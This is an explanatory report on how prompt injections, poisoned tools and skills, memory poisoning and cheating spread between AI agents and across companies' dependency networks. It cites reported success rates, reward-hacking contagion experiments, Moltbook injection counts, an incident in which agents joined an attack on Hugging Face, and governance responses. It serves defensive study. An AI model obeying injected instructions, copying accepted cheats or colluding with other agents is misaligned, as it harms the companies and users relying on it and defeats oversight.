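The whale belief spread widely. In one run, agents dropped their assigned work and began writing software to translate whale song. The belief in AI dominance spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Both kinds of belief spread less easily when the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to convince the rest. Papadopoulos and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, call the risk "real but currently limited".

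Zhang and colleagues got higher figures with a more direct attack. They ran unmodified OpenClaw on their own machines, infected one agent by hand and let it talk to a second. A trial succeeded only if the second agent stored the attacker's text, ran a harmful command after a restart and passed the text on. Across five models and 2,250 trials, 63% succeeded, with rates ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. In a third of the trials, the instructions arrived as a chat message, and 55% of those succeeded.

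Messages tend to lose force as agents pass them on, because each agent may rewrite them. Zhang and colleagues followed chains of up to five further agents and found that a "Coordinator directive" could become a "Peer suggestion" along the way. Chains that relied on messages reached three further agents on average, while chains that used a fixed web page reached about four.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) covers more routes, each in less detail. It reports 14 ways to attack a system of six agents. Before the researchers added defences, 31.2% of injections succeeded.

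### Tool descriptions and skills

An attacker can also hide instructions in the tool descriptions used by the Model Context Protocol. The model reads these descriptions before it picks a tool, so a hidden instruction can reach it even if it never calls that tool. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that a malicious server can use such instructions to extract sensitive data while looking legitimate to the agent. Chu presents this as one of three "production incidents" but describes only what a server "can" do and names no victim.

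A poisoned tool description spreads differently from a message. One server can send it to every agent that connects, so the attacker can reach many companies without any agent copying it. The attack would spread beyond those agents only if one of them published or changed a tool, or recommended one to other agents.

OpenClaw users can add "skills", packages of instructions and sometimes code, from a public marketplace called ClawHub. In a third of the *AgentWorm* trials, the infected agent recommended a malicious skill whose setup instructions contained the attack. These attacks succeeded 82% of the time, far more often than those sent through chat messages or web pages. Attacks on the model GLM-5 succeeded 39% of the time by message and 90% by skill. Agents may treat setup instructions as a normal part of installing something but find a stranger's request in a chat more suspicious.

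Because the researchers had placed the skill packages on the test machines in advance, the high rate mainly shows how readily agents follow a skill's instructions. It is weaker evidence of how often an agent would fetch an unknown skill from the marketplace on another agent's advice.

Criminals have already used ClawHub to spread malware. Fortune (2026) describes an OpenSourceMalware report that found 14 fake skills, uploaded within days, posing as cryptocurrency trading tools. One reached the site's front page and tricked people into pasting a command that downloaded harmful scripts. These skills relied on malicious code and human mistakes, so they resemble the poisoned LiteLLM packages more than an instruction passing between agents.

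### Shared memory and documents

Malicious instructions can outlast a conversation because many agents keep notes or configuration files and read them again at the start of the next session. In 90 further trials, Zhang and colleagues restarted infected agents five times each. The attacker's text was still there every time, because no agent removed it. Chu describes a slower version, in which an agent reads a poisoned document during an ordinary web search, saves part of it to long-term memory and acts on it weeks later in an unrelated task. By then, an investigator may have no reason to look at the search.

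Getting text into an agent's memory may not be very hard. Chu cites a 2025 experiment, MINJA, in which attackers who could only send ordinary queries injected text successfully 98.2% of the time. For the attack to work, the agent must also retrieve that text later and obey it.

Lee and Tiwari showed how much the spread of malicious instructions depends on which memories agents retrieve. They simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents, which chatted in random pairs and recalled three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a model had rated them. When the attacker's text included a request for the highest rating, GPT-4o rated it 10 out of 10 on average, compared with 1.94 without the request. With the request, the infection reached all ten agents in the smallest town in about five turns and all 50 in the largest in about eleven. Without it, the infection died out after three turns because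 agents recalled other memories instead.

Files can also carry an attack between different kinds of agent. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* describes a laboratory worm that spread through stored files, without human action, between agent frameworks, the software in which developers build and run agents. The paper argues that reading can be more dangerous than writing in such systems. Conventional integrity protections focus on who may change a file, but an agent that can only read the file can still take instructions from it.

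Papadopoulos and colleagues used files to test longer chains. Pairs of agents met briefly and exchanged messages, then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved to files. Some beliefs survived ten meetings nearly intact, but many changed. One message began as a claim that AI agents owed their existence to American technology, and several meetings later it had become a remark about the Linux software the agents ran on. The versions that lasted included an instruction for each agent to copy the text word for word.

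### Cheating that spreads without an attacker

Agents can also pick up bad behavior from each other without an attack. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for each round it worked. The agents wrote code for programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They were instructed not to tamper with the tests or special-case a test's inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent could fail honestly, report the problem or cheat.

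Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Only 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, which an automatic check marked "accepted" or "rejected". Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and the teams had no example to follow, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced the difference between teams and agents working alone to a sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests counted as accepted.

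Rejecting cheats only partly stopped other agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid offers two explanations for the copying, which may both be true. The "accepted" label may work as permission, and agents often mentioned it in their written reasoning. A cheat also shows agents how to pass a test that no honest code can pass, which would explain why they copied even rejected ones.

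Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each saw the work of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

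The habit of cheating did not pass easily from one agent to another through notes. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. An instruction designed to survive in a file would presumably pass through notes more easily than a habit that nobody was trying to spread.

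Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task contained a test that honest work could not pass, which must be less common in real projects. The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid cites other work in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which models copy cheats more often may depend on the task.

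Other groups of agents have behaved similarly. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the proof-checking program, and within 27 minutes fake proofs of the remaining problems had spread through a shared library. Some agents checked the fakes, warned the others and filed complaints, but Vaid notes that they had no tools to stop the spread.

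There has also been a case outside an experiment on cheating. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart found a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Anderson suggests in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents in such groups may be more likely to misbehave when others do. If so, a company that runs hundreds of copies of one model should not count on some of them to behave well when the others do not.

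### How closely the experiments resemble real companies

Agents at different companies often run different models, which should slow an attack tailored to one of them. But Gu and colleagues designed their image using two models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, and it infected almost all the agents in a group where half ran each model. An attacker would need similar access to the models that the target companies use, or would have to rely on an image made for one model working on another. Written instructions are easier to adapt. Zhang and colleagues adjusted their attack for Hermes Agent, a framework with separate code and additional security features, and infected its agents at comparable rates.

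Obedience varies even more. The five models in the *AgentWorm* tests were popular with OpenClaw users or came from Nvidia, and none was from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the 63% may be too high for companies that use those firms' models. But an agent that refuses once is not necessarily safe. Attacks on DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded 54% of the time on the first attempt and 78% within three, and a real attacker could keep trying for longer. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that agents with no task of their own were easier to infect than busy ones, so the results may overstate the danger to companies whose agents have fixed jobs.

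The laboratory results look worse because the tests left out safeguards, but real users often leave them out too. OpenClaw has a setting that isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, and it stopped the worm completely when Zhang and colleagues turned it on. None of the user-published configurations they examined had the controls needed to stop the worm from spreading. In the *Mind Viruses* tests, adding a warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions gave nearly complete protection. The warning takes almost no effort to add, but the researchers had not evolved the ideas to get around it.

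### What researchers found on Moltbook

The best field evidence comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site launched in late January 2026 whose users are AI agents. *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, counted 506 prompt injections aimed at AI readers in 19,802 posts from about 72 hours of activity.

In their report, Riegler and Gautam describe these posts as instructions that an agent reading them "could" carry out, but they did not measure how many agents did. One account wrote 60 of the posts, nearly all identical, asking readers to upvote the post and follow an account. The votes might have shown whether readers complied, but Riegler and Gautam do not give them for these posts. An agent that obeyed would have made the post more prominent, but it would not have copied the instruction into a post of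 its own, which is the third stage of a self-spreading attack. Most of the messages lacked that stage if they resembled this one.

People probably directed much of this activity. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler says that the most prolific manipulators "were instructed to have this behaviour". Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* also found posts that appeared to target other agents deliberately, though it leaves open whether a person or an agent devised them.

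Keane (2026), in *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, classified 13,799 of 137,014 items in a larger Moltbook sample as injections, or about 10%, compared with 2.6% of posts in the Simula sample. The two studies used different samples and methods, and a few busy accounts can change the result considerably. Keane blames a single agent for skewing an earlier, smaller sample.

Some of the attempts probably worked. In a security test reported by The Decoder, 91% of injection attacks on an OpenClaw agent running Gemini 3 Pro succeeded. The agent scored 2 out of 100 for security, while one running Claude Opus 4.5 scored 39. Many agents on Moltbook used OpenClaw, but the tester chose the attacks, so the success rate for the 506 posts could be different.

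The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that one malicious injection can spread through a whole network of agents. The experiments make that plausible, but the counts from Moltbook do not show that it happened there.

There appears to be no public record of a self-spreading instruction moving from one company's agents to another's. This may be due less to strong defences than to how rarely companies seem to deliberately link their agents to those of other companies. Such an infection would also be hard to recognise, because Fernhill's logs would contain an answer from its parcel tracker, followed by a refund that its own assistant had permission to make.

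The July attack crossed a company boundary, but METR describes OpenAI's agents recruiting one another, not taking over agents at Hugging Face. The Composio intrusion came closer to the path described here, because the intruder went through one internal agent to reach other automated systems. However, the intruder appears to have directed the attack rather than leaving the instructions to spread by themselves.

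## How far can one compromise spread?

An intruder at the logging firm that handles the connector's error reports could read Fernhill's customer records. A map of the services can show who else is at risk. It has an arrow from each service to every service that trusts it, and a compromise spreads in the direction of the arrows. One arrow runs from the logging firm to the connector company, and others run from there to Fernhill and the connector's other customers.

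### Everything within reach

Suppose two more invented shops, a bookshop and a tea merchant, use the same connector as Fernhill, and the bookshop also uses the same parcel tracker. Fernhill, the connector company and the parcel tracker all rent the same model.

| Compromised component | Services that trust it directly | Services within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Connector company, parcel tracker, Fernhill | 5: those three, the bookshop and the tea merchant |
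| Logging firm | Connector company | 4: the connector company and all three shops |
| Connector company | Fernhill, bookshop, tea merchant | 3 |
| Parcel tracker | Fernhill, bookshop | 2 |
| Database company | Fernhill | 1 |
| Open-source library | Fernhill | 1 |
| Fernhill | None | 0 |

The last column comes from a list that starts with the compromised component. Each round adds every service that arrows lead to from those already on the list, until a round adds nothing new. For the logging firm, the first round adds the connector company, the second adds the three shops, and the third adds nothing. The logging firm can therefore expose four companies, although it has only one customer on the map.

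This is a worst case because it assumes that a compromise crosses every arrow and takes over the whole company at the other end. A narrowly scoped token would give an intruder much less access. A more accurate map would be far larger, with a separate entry for each account, token and machine.

In practice, a compromise may also fail to spread through some dependencies. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) warns that one compromised indirect dependency can undermine a whole installation. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reproduced 40 flagged cases in an isolated environment and ran 200 flagged skills with a live agent to test which flaws an attacker could reach. It recommends that skill registries prioritize flaws in a skill's own code over alerts about its dependencies.

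### The chance of crossing each link

A more realistic calculation assumes that a compromise crosses each link with probability p. If k other services trust each service, one compromised service passes the compromise to R = kp others on average. Epidemiologists call R the reproduction number. Those R services pass it to R² more, and so on, so the expected total, including the first service, is 1 + R + R² + R³ + … If R is below 1, this sum equals 1/(1−R).

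| k | p | R | Expected total | Chance that it never leaves the first service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 2.5 services | 52% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5 services | 41% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | Depends on the size of the network | 24% |

Raising p by a third, from 0.15 to 0.2, doubles the expected total. Compromises also vary widely around the average of five services, with 41% stopping at the first service and a few spreading to many more than five.

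At p = 0.3, each compromised service passes the compromise to more than one other on average, and the sum has no finite value. The spread still dies out by chance about 60% of the time. Otherwise it becomes an outbreak, which stops only when too many of the remaining links lead to services that are already compromised. If each service also trusts four others, chosen at random, an outbreak reaches about 40% of the network, which is 400 services out of 1,000 or 40,000 out of 100,000.

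A service is at greater risk when a compromise can reach it by several routes. The model provider can affect Fernhill directly, through the connector company, or through the parcel tracker. With p = 0.2 on every link, a compromise spreads along the direct route 20% of the time and along each of the longer routes 4% of the time. The chance that it reaches Fernhill by at least one route is 1 − 0.8 × 0.96 × 0.96, or about 26%.

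There is no good general estimate of p for AI-enabled services. In the Composio breach, 0.3% of connections leaked, which came to more than 5,000. This suggests that a small p can be little reassurance when k is very large.

R also depends on how long a compromise lasts. In a model of their worm, Zhang and colleagues assumed that each agent was in contact with five others per cycle and that people cleaned up 5% of infected agents per cycle. They calculated an R of between 21 and 32, depending on how often the attack succeeded. R is this high because an agent stays infected for 20 cycles on average and keeps trying to infect others throughout. By the same formula, cleaning up half the infected agents per cycle would reduce R to between about 1.6 and 2.4, and getting it below 1 would require cleaning up between 67% and 81%. The success rates came from laboratory agents without the safeguards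 that stopped the worm, so real values of R could be much lower.

### Why hubs matter

Real services don't all have the same number of connections. Write k_in for the number of services that a given service trusts, and k_out for the number that trust it. Then

R = p⟨k_in k_out⟩/⟨k_in⟩

where the angle brackets mean an average over all services. A compromise reaches a service through something the service trusts, so a service that trusts many others is more likely to catch it. The formula therefore gives more weight to the k_out of services with a high k_in.

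In a network of 100 services with p = 0.15, where each service trusts four others on average, R is 0.6 if the services are all alike, and the spread dies out. If ten of them are instead hubs, which each trust 22 others and have 22 others trusting them, while the other 90 have two links in each direction, the average is still four, but ⟨k_in k_out⟩ rises from 16 to 52. R becomes 0.15 × 52/4 = 1.95, so an outbreak is now possible.

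The hubs have this effect only because they also trust many others. If 22 services trust each hub but every service trusts exactly four, R goes back to 0.6. If each hub trusts one other service, and the other services trust more to make up the difference, R falls to about 0.38. A widely trusted supplier that trusts few others is seldom compromised through the rest of the network, although an intruder who breaks into it directly can still do great damage. Fernhill's connector company has links in both directions, because it relies on the logging firm and the model provider, and all three shops rely on it.

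The formula assumes that p is the same everywhere and that services connect at random. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), which models how false claims pass between agents, uses a more general rule. It puts the strength of every link into a matrix (a grid of numbers) and calculates its largest eigenvalue, which is roughly the factor by which the spread grows or shrinks each round. The spread dies out if this eigenvalue is below 1. When all services are alike, the eigenvalue is kp.

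Hubs also appear in experiments. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tracked an infection that passed between AI agents through things they wrote and shared. The three largest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 others directly, and each was the most-read agent in its run. R, the average number of agents that each infected agent infects, later fell below 1 as the agents ran out of uninfected readers.

### When many companies share one supplier

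A compromise in a shared dependency can affect many firms at once without spreading from one to another. Suppose ten firms each have their own supplier, and each supplier has a 2% chance of compromise in a given year. On average, 0.2 firms a year would be affected, or one every five years. If all ten use a single supplier with the same 2% chance, the average is still 0.2.

But the pattern of losses is very different. With separate suppliers, at least one firm suffers a loss in about 18% of years, but the chance that all ten do in the same year is 0.02 to the tenth power, or about 10⁻¹⁷. With a single supplier, no firm suffers a loss in 98% of years, and all ten do in the other 2%.

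The figure of 10⁻¹⁷ holds only if the suppliers are independent. If all ten rely on the same open-source library, and the library has a 0.1% chance each year of a compromise that affects them all, the chance of a joint failure is also about 0.1%, roughly a hundred trillion times higher. A firm that chooses a different supplier from its competitors may therefore gain much less protection than it expects.

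A common supplier can still be the better choice if it is safer. Suppose its yearly chance of compromise is 0.5%, compared with 2% for each separate supplier. Across ten firms, the expected number of losses falls from 0.2 to 0.05 a year. Ten firms failing together may do more harm than ten failing at different times, for instance because their customers have nowhere else to go. But the joint failure would have to do more than four times as much harm as the ten separate failures combined to cancel out the benefit. The common supplier's chance of compromise may not stay at 0.5%, however, because a supplier with ten customers is a more attractive target than a supplier with one.

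MCP servers that agents reach over the internet show some evidence of this trade-off. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to connect to 179 of them and reached 76, of which 65 were on Cloudflare's network. The sample overstates Cloudflare's share because 56 of the 76 came from Smithery, a registry whose reachable servers all share one hosting domain, but at least nine of the other 20 were also on Cloudflare.

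Smithery's shared hosting required a login at 53 of its 56 servers, compared with 10 of the 20 elsewhere. None of its servers let anonymous visitors list the tools, compared with seven elsewhere. The developers who chose Smithery may have been more careful anyway, as Sohail notes, and a login requirement is only one part of security. But it also stops outsiders from checking tool descriptions for hidden instructions before they sign up.

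### Maps of real dependencies

The largest map of the AI industry, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), covers companies. It used an AI model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and other public documents. Filtering left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. The paper counts how many organisations lie within two steps downstream of each major company. The figures below include only links in which one organisation supplies another.

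| Company | Direct supply links, in either direction | Organisations within two steps downstream |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 426 | 1,019 |
| Microsoft | 331 | 952 |
| OpenAI | 311 | 852 |
| Anthropic | 236 | 924 |
| Together AI | 78 | 877 |
| DeepSeek | 67 | 611 |

Google can reach more than a fifth of the organisations on the map in two steps. Together AI, which runs models for other companies, has less than a fifth as many direct links as Google but reaches almost as many organisations, presumably because some of its customers are themselves linked to many others. Counting only a supplier's direct customers would leave out this indirect reach.

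The map shows who supplies whom, so these figures are not estimates of how far a compromise would spread. Many of these relationships give the supplier no access to the customer's systems. Nvidia, for example, reaches 1,017 organisations in two steps, but selling a company chips doesn't normally provide a way into its accounts. The search also started from 36 model providers, so the map is most complete around them and probably overstates their importance. The links seem fairly reliable. When the researchers checked 50 by hand, 45 were right in every detail, one had the wrong status, and the sources for the other four could no longer be checked.

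In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mapped software instead of companies. They analysed 1.43 million public agent skills and traced the other skills, code packages and outside services that each one needed. Reuse was heavily concentrated, with 20 skills receiving 14% of links between skills. Most skills had few indirect dependencies, but some had very many. One skill for designing websites in the style of Windows 95 named three other skills and no packages, but it brought in 1,754 packages through those three.

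About 72% of skills' dependencies on npm packages came through another skill, so a developer who reads only the top-level skill will miss most of these dependencies. The package rimraf, for example, appeared directly in 1,495 skills and indirectly in 5,160 more. Jia and colleagues also found 194 skills linked to publicly reported malicious skills, 26 of them only through a dependency. The map covers published skills, many of which may have few or no users.

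*MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) came closest to mapping connections like Fernhill's. The researchers searched public code for configuration files that list the MCP servers an AI application uses, and found 9,200 entries. They matched 5,975 of these to one of 78,302 candidate servers, which left more than a third with no known destination. An entry shows that someone set up a connection, but not that anyone uses it, and the researchers have not yet measured how many of their matches are correct. The search also missed private configuration files, and most companies would keep theirs private.

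None of the three maps records which access tokens companies have issued or what the tokens allow, and a map of the Drift breach would have needed both.

### Research on cascading failures

Researchers studied cascades between connected systems long before AI-enabled services existed. The best-known model, from *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev and colleagues, 2010), has two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station needs one particular computer, and that computer needs the station. When some stations fail at random, their computers fail too. This cuts other computers off from the main part of their network, so they stop working and take down more stations. The failures go back and forth between the networks until nothing more breaks.

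A single network usually breaks up gradually as it loses parts, but two coupled networks can collapse suddenly once the initial damage passes a threshold, as *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) explains. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that a wide range in the number of links per node makes a single network more resistant to random failures but makes coupled networks more fragile. Later work by Parshani, Buldyrev and others, cited in *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Networks with Multiple Supply-Demand Links and Functionality Thresholds* (2017), found that weakening the coupling makes the collapse gradual.

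The model applies better to outages than to intrusions. A service whose tokens have been stolen keeps running, and most of Fernhill's dependencies go only one way. But responding to an intrusion can also cause outages. If the database company cancels the connector's token, Fernhill's assistant can no longer look up orders, and anything that depends on the assistant may stop too. Jia and colleagues also found dependency loops in real software, in about 30% of the skills that had dependencies.

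There is much less research on cascades that involve AI. In *SoK* (2026), Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at the Australian science agency CSIRO reviewed 226 sources on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, hospitals and banks. Only 23 dealt with spread from one system to another, compared with 157 on what AI lets attackers and defenders do. The reviewers call the evidence on spread "comparatively sparse" and say such cascades are hard to observe. They consider it plausible that a compromised model could affect many operators at once, and note that tools for listing a system's AI components are still immature.

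The review's main example is a hypothetical grid operator whose AI assistant reads a document that an attacker has altered. The assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, and a tired operator accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. Other tools then reuse the same wrong information. Each step is believable, but the review does not estimate how likely the whole sequence is.

### Reducing trust with distance

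*Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar of Ericsson, 2026) proposes a way to act on a dependency map. The system is for telephone networks in which one vendor's agents use another vendor's tools. Each tool has a trust score from 0 to 100. When a tool loses P₀ points for bad behaviour, every tool that depends on it within three steps loses P₀γ^h points, where h is the number of steps between them and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With the default γ of 0.5, if a tool loses 18 points, its direct dependents lose 9 points each, those two steps away lose 4.5 and those three steps away lose 2.25.

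The rule resembles the earlier calculation with p = 0.5, where the chance of a compromise getting through also halves with each extra step. But it uses only the shortest route, so it would ignore the two longer routes from the model provider to Fernhill. It may also be too lenient towards distant tools when the cause is theft, because a stolen administrator's token is just as powerful three steps from the original break-in.

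In simulations with three vendors and 30 tools, a faulty tool affected an average of 7.71 services when nobody shared warnings and 3.01 under the proposed system. Most of the improvement came from assumptions about speed. The researchers assumed that vendors without any trust system take three hours on average to notice a problem, while a standard warning arrives in about 55 milliseconds. Sending warnings between vendors through separate private links was enough to reduce the average to 3.24. In a separate test, the proposed system caught 92% of the affected tools, but about 32% of the tools it restricted had not been affected.

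The system is better suited to tools that gradually become unreliable than to intrusions. By default, a fully trusted tool must spend 24 hours under observation, during which it keeps its powers, and then another four hours under restriction before the system can revoke its trust.

### Where the calculations break down

Attackers choose where to start. In the network of 100 services where each service trusts four others and 22 services trust each hub, a compromise reaches an average of 2.5 services if it starts at a random service, 9.25 if it starts at a hub, and 1.75 if it starts anywhere else. An attacker who can find the hubs will therefore reach far more services than the overall average. Published maps of dependencies could help attackers find the hubs, although they can also look up which suppliers advertise the most customers.

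The formulas also assume that an attack succeeds or fails on each link independently, but the same method often works on many companies or on none. The Drift intruder could use one technique against hundreds of customers because they had all issued similar tokens. In the example with k = 4 and p = 0.2, if attacks on the four links always succeed or fail together, the average number of new victims is still 0.8, but there are none in 80% of cases and four in 20%.

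Hidden links lead an organization to underestimate its exposure. Fernhill's map would leave out the logging firm, so Fernhill would count five components that could harm it when there are six. It might also not know that the connector company and the parcel tracker rent the same model, in which case it would miss two of the three routes from the model provider.

Finally, p changes once defenders notice an attack. They cancel tokens (as Cloudflare did after the Drift theft), block addresses and disconnect suppliers. Some models of physical networks also allow for a response during the failure. *Strategy for stopping failure cascades in interdependent networks* (2018) describes one by Di Muro and colleagues in which failed parts next to the working network have a chance of being repaired while the cascade continues.

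A compromise can spread much further when defenders respond slowly. With R changed to 1.2 in the earlier example, an unchecked compromise can grow into an outbreak. If defenders halve p after the compromise has spread two steps, R drops to 0.6 and the expected total is about 5.8 services. If they take until the fifth step, the total is about 13.7. Attackers also react, though, and an intruder who loses one token may already have copied others.

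## Why can no single organisation govern the whole network?

After an intruder steals a supplier's tokens, each affected company can act only on its own part of the network. Fernhill can disconnect the connector company, but it cannot cancel the tokens other customers issued, search the logging firm's servers or repair the parcel tracker's tool. Companies may also decline to pay for protection they could afford, because an insecure partner could undo much of its value.

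### Three tiers of governance

In a study that the Australian AI Safety Institute released in August 2026, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute sort systems of agents into three tiers. The tier depends on the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

- Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can change or stop any of them.
- Under federated governance, several organisations run their own agents but accept common rules, which they agree among themselves or which an intermediary such as a marketplace sets.
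- In open environments, agents interact with no common authority, and any shared standards are voluntary.

Aviation has long used something like federated governance. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, and it is routine because both countries follow a framework set by the International Civil Aviation Organization.

Fernhill's assistant can operate in all three tiers in one afternoon. Fernhill alone governs its own software, and it has a contract with the connector company, but a customer's personal agent may appear in the chat window without any agreement in place. Reid and colleagues warn that a company can mistake such a system for one it fully controls.

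The paper examines what happens to four practices as common governance weakens. Attribution means working out which agent caused an outcome and who answers for it. Authorisation means making sure each agent acts within a mandate from someone entitled to give it. Oversight means that people can see what agents are doing, understand it and intervene. Evaluation means testing whether the whole system is fit for its purpose, before and during use.

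### One compromised tool in each tier

Suppose someone tampers with a parcel-tracking tool. It still returns the right location for each parcel but adds an instruction for AI models to approve a refund.

If Fernhill runs the tool and a separate refunds agent itself, its engineers can deal with the problem. They can trace a bad refund if they have recorded every message and tool call and given each agent its own identity. They can make the refunds agent check each request against the customer's order, instead of accepting it because the assistant sent it. They can also shut down the tool and both agents, then rebuild the system in a test environment and try the attack again.

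Fernhill may still get this wrong. Its records may be incomplete, or too tangled for anyone to find the decisive step. Some failures have no decisive step, because the harm came from several actions that were each reasonable. Staff who face constant approval requests may start to approve them by reflex. But Fernhill has the authority to fix all of these problems itself.

The work becomes harder if an outside company runs the tracking tool for the members of a delivery marketplace. Fernhill's log shows what the tool returned, but only the tracking company's log can show who changed it. Fernhill can restrict its own agents, but it needs the tracking company to lock out the intruder. Its staff can watch their own assistant, but they may not learn that dozens of other shops are paying the same strange refunds. They also can't run the tracking company's real system in their test environment, so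 they have to use an imitation based on guesswork.

Good marketplace rules would close much of this gap. Members could give their agents identities that every other member can check, report incidents to one another and test their systems together. They would also need to agree on vocabulary, since two companies' agents may use a field called "authorised" with different meanings. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026), a government summary of the study, advises organisations to settle safeguards, monitoring and escalation points before their agents start to interact. However, such rules bind only members, and the tracking company's own suppliers may not be members.

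Now suppose Fernhill's assistant finds the tool in a public registry. Reid and colleagues describe a similar scenario, in which an attacker slips a routine-looking update into a shared tool. Within hours, agents are following the update's hidden instructions at dozens of organisations that have no business relationship with one another. The scenario is hypothetical, but the poisoned LiteLLM releases spread through a public index in a similar way.

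Tracing responsibility in an open environment may lead only to an account that anyone could have opened. On Moltbook, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. A registry can remove a tool from its own list, but no one has the authority to withdraw it everywhere or can see all the agents that use it. Evaluation also becomes less informative, because tests can prove that a tool is able to misbehave but not that it will behave the same way outside the test.

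It may also be hard to find a person who knows what a tool does. Reid and colleagues cite UK AI Security Institute research in which the share of MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. A company can protect itself by treating all tool output as untrusted and limiting its agents to approved tools, but it then loses much of the flexibility that made an open registry attractive.

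### Why the records do not join up

The Drift theft left evidence at several companies. The intruder used the stolen tokens directly at Salesforce, so the queries did not need to pass through Salesloft's systems. Salesforce had records of the queries, but a customer might not be able to see everything that had happened in its own account. Larsen and colleagues advised victims to open a support case with Salesforce to find out what the intruder had searched for. Cloudflare began its company-wide response on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft told it about the theft, six days after the intruder had copied its support cases.

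Companies could design compatible logs. They would need a common way to identify agents, so that it is clear when an entry at Fernhill and an entry at the tracking company refer to the same one. Each company would also sign its own part of the record, using a cryptographic mark that only it can make but others can check. The signature shows that the company vouched for the entry and lets others detect later changes, but it does not prove that the event took place.

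According to Reid and colleagues, many of the necessary technical standards exist, but the large vendors may adopt different ones or implement the same one differently. No institution is clearly responsible for making the vendors' identity systems work together. Companies are probably also reluctant to share logs because the logs contain customers' data and reveal how their products work.

Even complete logs would record an intruder with a valid token as the token's rightful user. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that monitoring software usually looks for abnormal behaviour, so it may miss an intruder who does only what the trusted agent is allowed to do. Some actions may not appear in the agent's logs, because tools can operate outside the part of the system that a company monitors.

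The way the tokens were used exposed the Drift intruder. Larsen and colleagues published the names of the programs that had sent the queries and the internet addresses they came from. Many of the addresses belonged to Tor, a network that hides where traffic originates. But Salesloft had the list of addresses that Drift normally used, while Salesforce had the record of where the tokens were being used. Neither company could have recognised the theft from its own records alone, unless it noticed something as conspicuous as Tor.

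### What one side cannot undo

If an agent damages Fernhill's own database, an engineer can restore yesterday's backup. Once an agent's action has taken effect at another company, Fernhill needs either that company's cooperation, a dispute procedure in a contract, or a court. Reid and colleagues call this cross-boundary irreversibility. Reversing a deal depends on people and lawyers, so it takes much longer than the seconds in which agents can complete one.

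In one example, a company's agent negotiates with suppliers over server hardware. The company authorises it to spend up to $20,000, then realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in its access system. The agent checked its authority only when the negotiation began, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The seller has done nothing wrong and may already have set aside the stock. The buyer can only use the marketplace's dispute process.

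The buyer could have avoided this by making the agent check its authority again just before it committed. The marketplace could also allow a cooling-off period before deals become final. Both measures take time, and a cooling-off period works only if every seller accepts it.

Data is harder to take back than money. A seller can refund a payment, and both sides can confirm that it arrived, but a company that receives data by mistake cannot easily prove that it has deleted every copy. Cancelling a stolen access token also does not recover data the thief has already copied.

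### Why a careful company may leave itself unprotected

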